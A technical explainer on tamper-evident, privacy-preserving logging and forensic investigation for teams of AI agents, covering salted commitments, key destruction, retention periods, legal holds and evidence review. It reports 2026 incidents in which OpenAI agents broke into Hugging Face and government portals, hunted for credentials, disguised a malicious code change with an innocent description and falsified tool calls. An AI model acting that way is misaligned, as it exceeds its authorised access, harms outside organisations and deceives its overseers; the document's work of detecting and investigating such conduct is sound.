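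No method of computing that value is guaranteed to comply with the law. Encrypted and hashed personal data still count as personal data under the guidelines, and in its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the final recommendations are to keep all personal data off the chain if no technical solution can guarantee the right retention period.

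Even without the text, the time of the request and the authority behind it could identify the employee who wanted the filters. The guidelines count event logs and other metadata as personal data when they make a person identifiable, so the operator should protect those fields as it does the text.

### Logs that hold only hashes

A simple way to keep text out of a log is to store its hash instead. Sharif's format does this for agents' inputs and outputs. According to Help Net Security, Kuan's halo-record also hashes the values in each action and adds a summary from which software has removed secrets and personal data in common formats.

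A plain hash hides long, unpredictable text well, but anyone who obtains the hash of something short and predictable, such as a phone number, can recover the original by hashing every possibility until one matches. Current graphics cards can compute five billion SHA-256 hashes a second, which is enough to try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in two seconds.

The same attack works on whole messages if most of the wording is predictable. Suppose a thief knows that the planner always writes "Order … of F-210 at $…". With quantities up to 1,000 and prices up to $1,000 in one-cent steps, there are 100 million possible messages, and the same card can check them all in a fiftieth of a second. A redacted summary next to a plain hash makes the search easier, because the thief can read the wording and has to guess only the redacted part.

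A deliberately slow hash function helps somewhat. At a tenth of a second per guess, one processor would take about 32 years to try every phone number, but 10,000 processors would take 28 hours.

Plain hashes can also keep an investigator from learning what a message said. If the supplier produces a copy of the message "F-210 comes in boxes of ten", the investigator can compare its hash with the logged one to confirm that the company's agent received exactly that text. If nobody has a copy, the investigator has only a 32-byte hash and can't learn that anyone mentioned boxes. The investigator can't recover a free-form explanation by guessing, as someone could with a phone number, because a single different comma changes the hash.

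Sharif's format can include a SHA-256 hash of an action's full content. The hash stays in the log after the operator erases the content and can later prove that the content existed. But it also lets somebody recover the erased part if that part was short and the rest is easy to guess.

### Salted commitments

A salted commitment prevents this guessing. For a text *m*, the recorder does the following:

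1. It generates 32 random bytes, the salt *r*.
2. It computes the commitment *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*).
3. It puts *c* in the chain, and stores *r* and *m* elsewhere.

The company can prove what the message was by handing over *r* and *m*, which the reader uses to recompute *c*. It can erase the message by deleting both. The chain still verifies because it contained only *c*, and checkpoints that witnesses already hold remain valid. Anyone trying to guess the phone number from *c* would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

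The salt has to stay secret. If it were stored next to the commitment, as websites often store salts next to password hashes, a thief could try the ten billion numbers as before. Every text also needs a new salt. Otherwise, identical messages have identical commitments, and one leaked salt exposes them all. A salt and a commitment together take 64 bytes, or about 4.5 MB for the 70,000 messages on the July board.

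The EDPB accepts in its guidelines that a leftover commitment is useless if the scheme is "perfectly hiding" and the organisation has deleted the data and the salt. Strictly, that term means even unlimited computing power would not reveal the text. A salted hash doesn't quite meet that definition, although no realistic computer could search all the salts.

Once the salt is gone, nobody can confirm even a genuine copy of the message, which an investigator could still do with a plain hash. The company could send each message's salt to the supplier along with the message, but then the erasure is complete only when the supplier deletes its copy too.

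A dishonest operator could also use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence. The company could delete the researcher's reply about the box size and claim that it was only removing the phone number. The recorder should write a new entry for every erasure, stating which commitment it affects, who requested it, who approved it and on what grounds. Somebody outside the team that runs the agents should approve each erasure. The operator should also suspend the deletion of any message involved in a dispute, which the exception for legal claims allows.

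### Destroying keys

Deletion is difficult when the text is also in backups or in storage that nobody can overwrite. The operator can instead encrypt each session's or each person's messages under a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase them. The encrypted copies remain, but nobody can read them.

The recorder should still put a salted commitment in the chain and encrypt the salt together with the message. With some common encryption methods, such as AES-GCM, a dishonest operator can prepare one block of encrypted data that decrypts to two different messages under two keys, then choose which message to show during a dispute. The commitment prevents this because it matches only one of the messages.

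The operator also has to choose how much each key covers. A key for each session is easy to manage, but destroying it to remove one phone number also makes every other message in the session unreadable. A key for each person is more precise, but the recorder has to identify whom each message is about, and many messages concern several people. For the filter order, the best choice is probably one key for the session and another for each passage with contact details.

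Destroying a key erases the data only if no copy of the key survives. Anyone who restores the key from a backup of the key server, or stole a copy earlier, can still read the data. Any encryption may also eventually be broken, according to the guidelines, so the operator should still delete the encrypted text wherever it can.

After the operator destroys a session's key, an investigator can still see that the planner received a message from the researcher and then wrote to the buyer, as long as the fields recording this were not encrypted with the same key. The investigator can establish the order of events from these fields, but not why the buyer ordered 40 boxes.

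### Removing one field from an entry

The recorder can make a separate commitment for each field, rather than one for the whole entry, and compute the entry's hash from the list of commitments. The record of the planner's instruction had 12 fields, including the entry hash, so 11 need commitments. The company can then show the supplier the text and time without revealing its $2,000 spending limit. It sends those two fields with their salts, and only the commitments for the other nine. The supplier recomputes the entry's hash and checks it against the log. Any signature on the hash remains valid.

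The company can erase a field the same way, by deleting its value and salt. The salts are essential because a spending limit is even easier to guess than a phone number.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations*, an IETF presentation of the record format by Birkholz and colleagues, applies the idea to longer records. It recommends storing each tool call separately if the operator expects to redact or disclose parts of a session. The operator could then remove one piece of reasoning that contains personal data and keep the rest.

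The recorder has to make these divisions when it writes the entry. If the box size and the phone number share one commitment, the company can't later delete the number and still prove the box size. A separate commitment for each sentence is a sensible default for messages between agents, and adds 64 bytes per sentence.

A reader can see that a part is missing but can't tell whether the company had a good reason to withhold it. The company might call the sentence about boxes of ten a trade secret. The supplier can still point to the gap and ask a court or a neutral expert to inspect the text. The company can't substitute a different sentence, because it wouldn't match the commitment.

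### Masking before the recorder writes

Masking removes sensitive text before it enters the log, so the log holds no sensitive text to steal or erase later. Khan and K S built a recorder that leaves out messages, prompts, reasoning, commands and tool output by default. It searches the remaining fields for credentials and replaces any it finds with a label for the type. Its log was 20% of the size of the raw records and contained no credentials. Without the messages, though, the log would be little help in explaining the filter order.

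A recorder that keeps messages has to find the sensitive parts, which is hard because agents paraphrase. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by type and found that 184 were paraphrases, such as saying a patient was "being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code. In a test on 1,000 passages, searching for fixed patterns found 8% of the leaks. Adding software that recognises names and similar details raised this to 18%. Adding an AI model raised it to 93.4%, but 4.8% of harmless passages were wrongly flagged. Each false alarm could permanently remove something an investigator needs.

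Patterns should work better for keys, because many have a fixed format, but they can miss a password that somebody describes in a sentence. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors also don't cover credentials that a program prints and the model then reads.

Masking a key completely can remove useful evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents partly by matching stolen credentials, which they could not have done if OpenAI's records had shown only "Hugging Face token". The recorder should replace each key with a label and a hash. A plain hash is safe for a properly generated key because, unlike a phone number, the key is too long and random to guess. For passwords that people choose, the recorder should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a separate secret key.

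An operator can also mask the messages themselves before the receiving agent reads them. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tried this in 120 scenarios, leaks in messages and shared memory fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received information they needed. When this works, it is better than masking only the log, because the log still matches what the agents read and the agents hold less personal data. If the operator masks only the log, it must mask the harness's and the proxy's records identically, or comparing them will produce false reports of alteration.

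### Splitting the decryption key

Encryption gives little protection from the operator's own staff if one administrator can decrypt everything. The operator could instead require agreement from two of three people: its head of security, its data protection officer and an outside auditor. None of them could then decrypt the log or block an investigation alone.

The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The software treats the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a*, and computes *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. The three holders get *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3).

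If *s* = 7, *a* = 4 and the prime is 13, the shares are 11, 2 and 6. The first two holders subtract their shares to get 2 − 11 = −9, which has remainder 4 when divided by 13, so *a* is 4. They then compute 11 − 4 = 7, which is the key. Someone with only the share 11 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some value of *a*. Real keys are numbers of about 77 digits.

Once two holders have rebuilt the key, anyone who has it can decrypt everything it protects. The operator should therefore encrypt each session's key separately and have the holders approve one session at a time. Newer methods let the holders jointly decrypt a session key without rebuilding the main key.

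The arrangement slows down investigators, which matters during an attack. The company should be able to reach at least two holders at any hour, and should test the procedure in advance. If two holders lose their shares, nobody can read the log again.

### Who may open the log

Most people who use a log don't need its text. A developer who wants to know why an agent stalled can usually work with times, tool names and errors. An incident investigator needs the messages from the runs involved, and should get the agents' reasoning only if the messages leave the cause unclear. Nobody should be able to search all the text without a stated reason and a second person's approval.

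The operator needs a record of each time someone opens the log, showing who opened it, why, which entries they read and what they searched for. A key server is the better place to make this record, because nobody can read the text without requesting a key from it. The log's storage system isn't reliable for this, because an administrator can copy the files without going through the search page. The key server should write each request to its own sealed log before it releases the key, and a person who can't read the messages should review those requests.

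Searching the log with an AI model also counts as reading it. METR searched the July transcripts this way, and most investigators of a large incident will have to do the same. If the model runs on another company's servers, each search sends that company part of the log. The operator should record these searches like any others and check how long the company keeps the data it receives.

### Sharing evidence without opening everything

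In the dispute over the filters, the supplier needs only the messages about one order from the company's log. The company can send those messages with their salts and inclusion proofs. But the company chooses which ones to send. To limit this, it can also supply every other entry from the three agents' runs with the text withheld. The supplier can then count the withheld messages and see which ones the buyer had read before it ordered. A neutral expert can read those and report whether they matter.

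OpenAI used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. METR and Redwood's researchers read the July transcripts unredacted, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Their report states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is a useful safeguard for readers, who can't see the removed text themselves.

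But such access depends on the operator's terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only the events of 7–13 July. METR lists a slightly longer period, starting on 26 June, but also concentrated on that week. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, separately validated key findings. An operator can avoid some disputes over scope by agreeing before any incident on who may investigate and what they may see.

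Investigators can answer some questions without reading messages. For example, two companies can check whether the same stolen keys appear in both their logs by exchanging hashes of the keys. They should not exchange hashes of phone numbers or email addresses, because either company could recover the other's list by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

### Full capture and its dangers

The strongest reason to record full messages is that nobody can predict which details will matter. Before the filter order, a company minimising its data could reasonably have decided that packaging details were unnecessary. Recording full messages can also protect the people whose data they contain. If an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong recipient, the hospital needs the message to find out whose data it was and whom to warn.

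A full log puts information in one place that an attacker would otherwise have to collect from many systems. Some attackers may be agents. In July, agents searched for credentials and logs, and a complete message log contains both.

A log can also become a means of surveillance. The security-testing agent behind *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* sends its session logs to its developer, Alias Robotics, unless the user opts out. The company collected 26 million prompts from 123 countries in 14 months. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* sorts prompts by apparent intent, charts the hours at which users work, and retraces an hour and a half of one user's apparent attack. The company offers parts of the collection to partners and customers after removing the fields that identify users.

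Alias Robotics relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis under the GDPR that doesn't require consent, and cites the need to maintain and improve security tools. Many operators would probably rely on the same basis for an incident log. The EDPB's guidelines require that the processing be necessary and that people's rights not outweigh the organisation's interest. Operators also can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. For example, a manager who uses the filter company's log to check how quickly an employee answers the planner is using it for a purpose other than investigating an incident.

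There is a stronger case for logging full messages when agents can spend money, change records or contact outsiders, provided the operator encrypts the text, keeps keys out of it and limits who can read it. For an agent that only drafts internal text, it may be enough to log times, senders and commitments, and to delete the text itself after a few days. If agents handle medical records or similar data, the operator should first reduce what they send one another, so that the log contains less data that needs protecting.

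## Estimating storage and setting how long to keep records

An operator that records full messages also has to decide how much storage to buy and when to delete the messages. Text is cheap to store, but choosing when to delete it is harder because some incidents in 2026 took three months or more to discover. By then, an operator that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had no messages from the incident left to investigate.

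### Estimating the volume

The storage in use at any time is:

bytes per run × runs per day × days kept × number of copies

Storage per run depends mainly on whether the recorder saves each piece of text once or saves the model's whole input at every call. METR describes the July 2026 transcripts as often many millions of tokens long. At 4 bytes per token, which is about right for English text, a transcript of 5 million tokens would take 20 MB, and 1,300 of them would take 26 GB.

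Now suppose the agent calls its model 1,000 times, with an average input of 100,000 tokens, and a proxy saves every input in full. One agent's log takes 400 MB and the logs of 1,300 agents take 520 GB, although they contain no more information.

The prices below assume $0.023 per gigabyte per month, Amazon's US list price for standard cloud storage in 2025.

| What the recorder saves | One agent | 1,300 agents | Price per month for 1,300 agents |
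|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text once | 20 MB | 26 GB | $0.60 |
| The full input at every call | 400 MB | 520 GB | $12 |

Even at ten times this price, the larger log would cost only $120 a month. But the repetition increases as runs get longer. If each call adds the same amount of text and the harness never shortens the input, *n* calls produce a log (*n* + 1)/2 times as large as the text. That is 10.5 times after 20 calls and about 500 times after 1,000. The agent in the example repeats its text only 20 times because its harness drops or summarises older messages.

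Most companies need far less space. If the filter company's agents complete 150 runs a day and each run has 100,000 tokens, they produce 60 MB a day, or 22 GB a year. A backup doubles that. Images can take up far more space than text. A 1 MB screenshot at each of 1,000 calls adds 1 GB per agent, 50 times as much as the text. An operator should measure a week of real runs and use the mean size, because a few very long runs may take up most of the space and the median would barely reflect them.

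Storage becomes expensive at the scale of a large AI company. Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that OpenAI is analysing 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity by its agents. At the price above, storing that much data would cost about $1.15 million a month, which is still less than the cost of three days of the review.

An operator can also use the estimate to detect missing logs. In November 2025, a configuration mistake made one of OpenAI's services stop publishing audit-log events for some of its functions. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in log volume and discovered the problem only in February 2026, when customers reported it. An operator should compare actual with expected volume every day for each recorder separately, because high volume from one recorder can hide a drop in another when only the total is checked.

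### Removing the repetition

Storing each piece of text once, with a list of hashes for each model call, removes most of the repetition. If the pieces average 500 tokens, an input of 100,000 tokens has 200 pieces. A list of 200 hashes takes 6,400 bytes, and the lists for 1,000 calls take 6.4 MB. The agent's log shrinks from 400 MB to 26.4 MB, and an investigator can still rebuild every input exactly.

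If the log uses salted commitments to protect personal data, the recorder can't use them to find duplicates, because the same text gets a different commitment each time. It needs a separate keyed hash, with the key kept apart from the log so that someone who steals the log doesn't get it. If each session has its own encryption key, the recorder should look for duplicates only within a session. Otherwise, destroying one session's key could make text in another session unreadable. This restriction wastes little space, since most of the repetition is between calls in the same session.

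Saving only the changes works well for a harness that keeps rewriting its log file. To rebuild the latest version, software starts from the last full copy and applies every change since, so one lost change can make all later versions unreadable. Saving a full copy of the input every 100 calls limits the damage and adds only 4 MB per agent in the example.

Compression removes repetition in the remaining text, often shrinking it to a third of its size or less. The recorder has to compress text before encrypting it, because encrypted data has no patterns to compress. It should compute the hash from the original text, since a newer version of the compression program may produce different bytes from the same text.

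Dai and colleagues measured how repetition affected their ledger across 84 runs of coding agents. Two of the three harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step, and the recorder saved each version.

| Stored data | Size relative to the harnesses' records |
|---|---|
| Every version of the records in full | 7.61 |
| Only the part of each version after its first difference from the previous one | 1.95 |
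| The whole ledger as the database stored it, with compression | 2.78 |
| One copy of the records, plus the independent recorder's own entries | 1.08 |

The independent recorder's entries took up 8% as much space as the records, so a second record need not add much storage. However, an operator that keeps only one copy of the harness's record loses the earlier versions, which can show that the harness changed an entry during the run. Saving the changes preserves that evidence but takes about twice as much space as the records.

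The ratio varied widely between harnesses. The stored ledger was 2.64 times the size of SWE-agent's records but 9.14 times the size of aider's, probably because aider averaged only about two model calls per run, so its records were short. With DeepSeek's model in place of GPT-5.5, the stored ledger was 1.60 times the size of the records, and the necessary part was 1.03 times their size. No run lasted more than seven minutes, and a harness that keeps rewriting its whole file for several days would repeat much more data.

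### Sampling, flags and summaries

An operator can save more space, and hold less personal data, by keeping only some of its records. The simplest way is to keep a random sample of messages, but explaining an incident usually takes a chain of them. If the recorder keeps each message independently with probability *q*, it keeps a full chain of *n* messages with probability *q*ⁿ.

| Share of messages kept | Chance that a five-message chain survives whole |
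|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Sampling whole tasks is much better. Every message in the filter order can carry the same task identifier. Each recorder computes a keyed hash of the identifier and keeps the task if the result falls in the lowest tenth of possible values. All the recorders then make the same choice without communicating, and the agents can't predict it. The whole chain is kept one time in ten, 10,000 times as often as when messages are sampled separately. The operator has to sample by task rather than by agent, because three separately sampled runs would all be kept only one time in 1,000.

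Task sampling still fails when messages cross from one task to another. The agents on the July message board were working on separate tasks, so a 10% sample would have kept records for about 120 of the 1,200 agents. For a chain of messages through three agents, the chance of keeping all three agents' records would have been 1 in 1,000.

A one-off incident also has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample entirely. A fault would have to occur in 22 separate tasks before the operator had a 90% chance of holding a complete record of at least one case. Operators can therefore use sampling to measure how common a fault is, but it is unreliable for finding out what went wrong with a particular order.

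If only the sessions that a monitor flags are kept, the records of any incident it misses at the time are lost. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, OpenAI learned of this only in August, while reviewing its models' past activity. If OpenAI had kept only the sessions its monitors flagged in June, it would probably have had no record of the access to review.

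Flags are more useful for extending the retention period. When a monitor flags a session, the operator can keep the records of the whole task longer, along with the session records of any agents that exchanged messages with it, because the flagged agent may have acted on a message from an agent whose own session looked harmless.

Summaries take very little space, but whoever writes them has to decide what matters before anyone knows what went wrong. METR used AI models to summarise parts of the July transcripts. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it an innocent description, but the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR could check the transcript again with another model, but if only the summary had been kept, there would have been nothing to check it against.

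How much to log should depend on what an agent can do. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less logging than one that can move money, change records, contact outsiders or reach live systems. For agents with those powers, storage is too cheap to justify logging only a sample of messages. An operator can sample messages from low-risk agents, as long as those agents can't pass messages to the higher-risk ones.

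### How late incidents come to light

An operator should base the retention period on how long incidents go undetected. During a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, staff contained an agent within an hour after monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, but other incidents of 2026 took much longer to discover or trace.

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
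| Attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July | 7–11 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI found it in mid-August | About 8 weeks |
| Posts on DSE wiki | From 16 June | Outside researchers found them in late August | About 10 weeks |
| New South Wales government website | June | OpenAI found it on 29 September | 13–17 weeks |

The affected organisation may learn of an incident much later than the operator does. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the timeline of a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first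 asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the access.

Routine deletion after 90 days would have erased the records of 18 June on 16 September, six days before the agency asked about them. It would have erased the last June records on 28 September. OpenAI discovered the New South Wales access the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

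The known delays are probably too short to use as a guide, because they cover only incidents that somebody has found. OpenAI is still working back through its records month by month and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. If an operator has deleted its older records, it may never discover incidents from that period.

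A reasonable minimum retention period allows for both slow discovery and slow response. The New South Wales access could have taken up to 120 days to discover. In the Medicare case, about 38 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and the agency's first questions. Together these delays total about 158 days, so six months leaves less than a month to spare. A year is a safer default for the full text of messages from agents that can act outside the company, if the operator can justify it under privacy law. For the filter company, that means storing 22 GB, plus backups.

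The retention period should start when the whole task ends, not when each agent sends its message. Otherwise, routine deletion removes the first messages of a long task while the last ones are still in the log. If the recorder stores repeated text only once, it has to keep that text until the retention period has ended for every task that uses it.

### How long model providers keep their copies

Investigators can use a provider's copies of model calls only until the provider deletes them. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's copies within 24 hours of the calls in their main GPT-5.5 test. Under standard terms in mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic deleted most API data within 30 days, and Google kept Gemini API prompts for 55 days to check for abuse. All of these periods would have ended before Services Australia received its email. Providers often change their terms, so an operator should check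 the current period for each product and account it uses.

Some customers choose to have the provider keep nothing. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a new safety system for customers with "Zero Data Retention". The system can analyse their content for serious abuse, then discard it and keep only narrowly defined signals of any abuse found. This protects privacy, but the signals won't help an investigator check what one agent told another.

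An operator that wants to use the provider's copies as evidence should retrieve them within a day or so. Once the copies are on its own machines, the operator can alter them too, so it should immediately send their hashes to a witness. Having an outside auditor retrieve the copies directly is even better.

### The EU AI Act, AIUC-1 and payment cards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) sorts these events into those that help identify risks or substantial modifications, those needed for monitoring after a system reaches the market, and those needed for monitoring its operation.

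Article 19 applies to providers, which in the Act means organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can set a different period.

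These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported as in force in July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone system for a listed use, in areas such as employment, education or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
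| System embedded in a product that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The three articles don't require logs to be tamper-evident or to include the text of messages between agents, and they don't mention hashes, signatures or witnesses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but that doesn't stop an operator from rewriting its own log. A company could therefore meet the Act's logging rules with a log that it can edit unnoticed. The filter company's buyer probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

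AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, appears to go further. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that the standard now requires tamper-evident logging while agents run, and that insurers are starting to ask about it too. Kuan plans to sell a service that would help companies meet such a requirement, so a buyer should check the standard's current text, including whether it accepts a hash chain with no outside witness.

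PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least a year, with the latest three months immediately available. They must also have a mechanism that raises an alert when someone changes existing log data. These rules were written for system logs rather than agents' messages, but the same division between recent and archived records would suit an incident log.

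### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends routine deletion for records that may matter in a dispute or investigation. An operator should impose one at the first credible sign of trouble, because confirming an incident can take longer than the retention period. In the filter case, the company should impose the hold when the supplier refuses to take back the surplus.

The hold has to cover the suspicious message, what led to it and what followed from it. From the planner's instruction, the company can follow the parent hashes back to the employee's request and the researcher's reply, and follow the reading entries forward to the buyer and its order. It should keep all the model inputs, tool results and instructions along the way, and the keys and salts needed to read and check them. If agents used a shared board, the company should hold the whole board until investigators know which agents read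 what.

Because many systems delete data, a company that puts a hold on deleting its records also has to suspend the expiry of backups and the destruction of encryption keys. It should ask the supplier and the model provider to preserve their records too, because its own hold doesn't apply to them.

A court-ordered hold can override a company's normal retention policy. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September.

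Holds also reduce privacy, because they keep personal data beyond its normal deletion date. Each hold should have a named owner, a reason, a precise scope and a review date. The operator should record in the sealed log when a hold starts, changes scope or ends. Otherwise, it could delete a message that was under a hold and later claim that no hold had covered it.

### Evidence that deletion happened on schedule

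A reader who finds a message missing needs to know whether the operator deleted it under a normal rule or destroyed it to hide something. With salted commitments in the chain, the operator can make routine deletion checkable as follows:

1. The recorder writes the retention rule into the log before the rule takes effect, and gives each message a deletion date when its task ends.
2. Before deleting anything, the deletion program checks for holds.
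3. It deletes the expired texts and their salts, including the backup copies.
4. It writes a deletion entry with the time, the rule and the list of affected commitments.
5. The next checkpoint, which covers this entry, goes to the witnesses.

Suppose the filter company keeps messages for a year. The planner's instruction was entry 1,226 on 12 May 2026, in the batch from 1,201 to 1,260. If the other messages in the batch belong to tasks that ended the same day, the deletion entry of 12 May 2027 might list every message in the batch except the five from the filter order, which are under a hold. A reader can check that every missing text appears in a deletion entry, that its retention period had ended and that no hold covered it.

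Early deletion needs a separate check, because the company could destroy a text in June 2026 and wait until May 2027 to write the deletion entry. Each month, an auditor can choose random unexpired messages and ask the company to produce their texts and salts. If the company has secretly deleted 10% of the messages, it has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing a check of 30 messages. If it has deleted only one embarrassing message, a random check will probably miss it.

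The operator may eventually also want to delete the commitments and other details of old entries. Crosby and Wallach's tree log allows this through "safe deletion". In one version, the hash of each branch also covers the latest deletion date of any entry below it. The operator can then discard a whole branch and keep only its top hash and that date. A reader can verify that every entry in the branch had passed its deletion date, provided the recorder assigned the dates correctly.

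None of these methods can prove that no copy survives. A deletion entry shows only that the operator had claimed, by a certain time, to have deleted the text. But if the operator later produces the text and a salt that together match the old commitment, that is strong evidence that someone kept a copy.

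## Investigating an incident from the logs

An investigator could explain the filter order in an afternoon, while METR needed three visits to OpenAI and still left questions open. The same procedure suits both cases:

1. Stop all deletion.
2. Copy the evidence and hash the copies.
3. Check the log's seals and checkpoints before reading any messages.
4. Record everyone who handles the evidence, starting with the first copy.
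5. Merge the sources into one timeline.
6. Trace messages back from the harm to its origin.
7. Mark each finding with who wrote the evidence for it.

### Securing the evidence

A legal hold stops scheduled deletion, but some evidence disappears without anyone deleting it. The IETF's 2002 guidelines on collecting evidence advise investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest, and not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting. When an incident involves a team of agents, investigators should first copy the running containers and any entries still in a recorder's memory, then the shared services where agents can edit files, then the model provider's copies. They can leave a sealed log in write-once storage until last. If the agents are still causing harm, the operator has to stop them before anyone collects evidence, preferably by cutting their network access and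 pausing their containers.

The hold should cover the models too, because investigators may need to rerun an agent to find out why it acted as it did. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had run about 95% of the agents involved, and METR could not use it.

In its 2006 guide to forensics for incident responders, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends analysing only a copy of the evidence and checking its hash against the original's. The copy should contain the stored bytes, since a dashboard export may shorten long messages. The operator should also give the list of hashes to an outsider the same day, so that nobody can later swap the copy without being detected.

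Investigators should check the seals before reading the entries, because someone who already suspects the planner may be tempted to explain away a failed check. If a check fails, part of the log may still be usable. Suppose the log matches the 09:10 checkpoint, which covers 1,200 entries, but not the 09:20 checkpoint, which covers 1,260. The first 1,200 entries are then unchanged since 09:10, and the problem lies in the next 60.

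NIST's guide also calls for a chain of custody, which records each person who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. For agents' logs, it should include any AI model that reads them, with its version, its instructions and the entries it received. Otherwise, nobody can repeat a search that found nothing or work out which entries it skipped.

### From the harm back to its origin

The harness and the proxy both recorded the planner's instruction to the buyer. The merged timeline should list this as one event with two sources and show any difference between the two records. Investigators should convert all times to UTC, note each clock's error and keep the original times. If the times contradict the order given by the parent hashes, investigators should use the hash order.

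The investigator starts with an event that someone outside the system can confirm, in this case the supplier's record of an order for 40 boxes. The investigator then finds the tool call that placed the order, the model call that produced it, and the input to that model call, which contains the planner's instruction. The planner's input contains the researcher's reply with the box size, so the planner received the size but did not pass it on.

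In larger incidents, the investigation branches at every step because one model input can hold hundreds of messages, any of which may have influenced the agent. Investigators should list the branches they didn't follow. They should also trace forward from the origin, since other agents may have acted on the same bad message.

For the filter order, the marked findings might look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Who wrote it | How far to trust it |
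|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer ordered 40 boxes | Supplier's order record | The other party | High, since the company's log agrees |
| The planner had received the box size | Planner's model input | The proxy | High if the provider's copy matches |
| The planner left the box size out | Planner's model output | The proxy and the harness | High, for the same reason |
| Nobody else told the buyer about boxes | No such text in the buyer's inputs | The proxy | Only as far as tests show the log is complete |
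| The planner thought the form counted single filters | Planner's reasoning | The planner | A lead to check |

### What courts ask of machine-made records

In US federal courts, whoever offers a record has to produce enough evidence that it is what they claim it is. For machine-made records, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows them to do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify these facts in writing instead of testifying, and to certify copied data by a method such as comparing hashes. Certification covers only authenticity, so the opposing party could accept that a log is genuine and still argue that its contents are false.

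US courts generally don't treat a machine's output as hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers statements by people. The employee's request is such a statement, so the company might need an exception to use it, such as the one for regularly kept business records. An agent's message is harder to classify, because no person made it but it can be just as false as a person's statement. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it.

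English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over missing money using figures from its Horizon accounting software, which turned out to have serious faults. An operator that offers an agent log as evidence should therefore disclose the recorder's known faults and test results.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating teams of agents, notes that the relevant EU laws leave admissibility to national courts. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have helped claimants by letting courts presume causation in some AI cases. Claimants may therefore need a log that shows why something happened as well as what happened.

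### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 160 years to read the July transcripts if they averaged 5 million tokens. METR's team of three had six days on site. The team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the team's processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

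The AI analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They listed relevant entries and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Other analysts read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote summaries. Altogether they produced well over a thousand pages. METR checked what it could by hand but had to accept much of the rest.

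METR knows of several errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which METR discovered only on its third visit.

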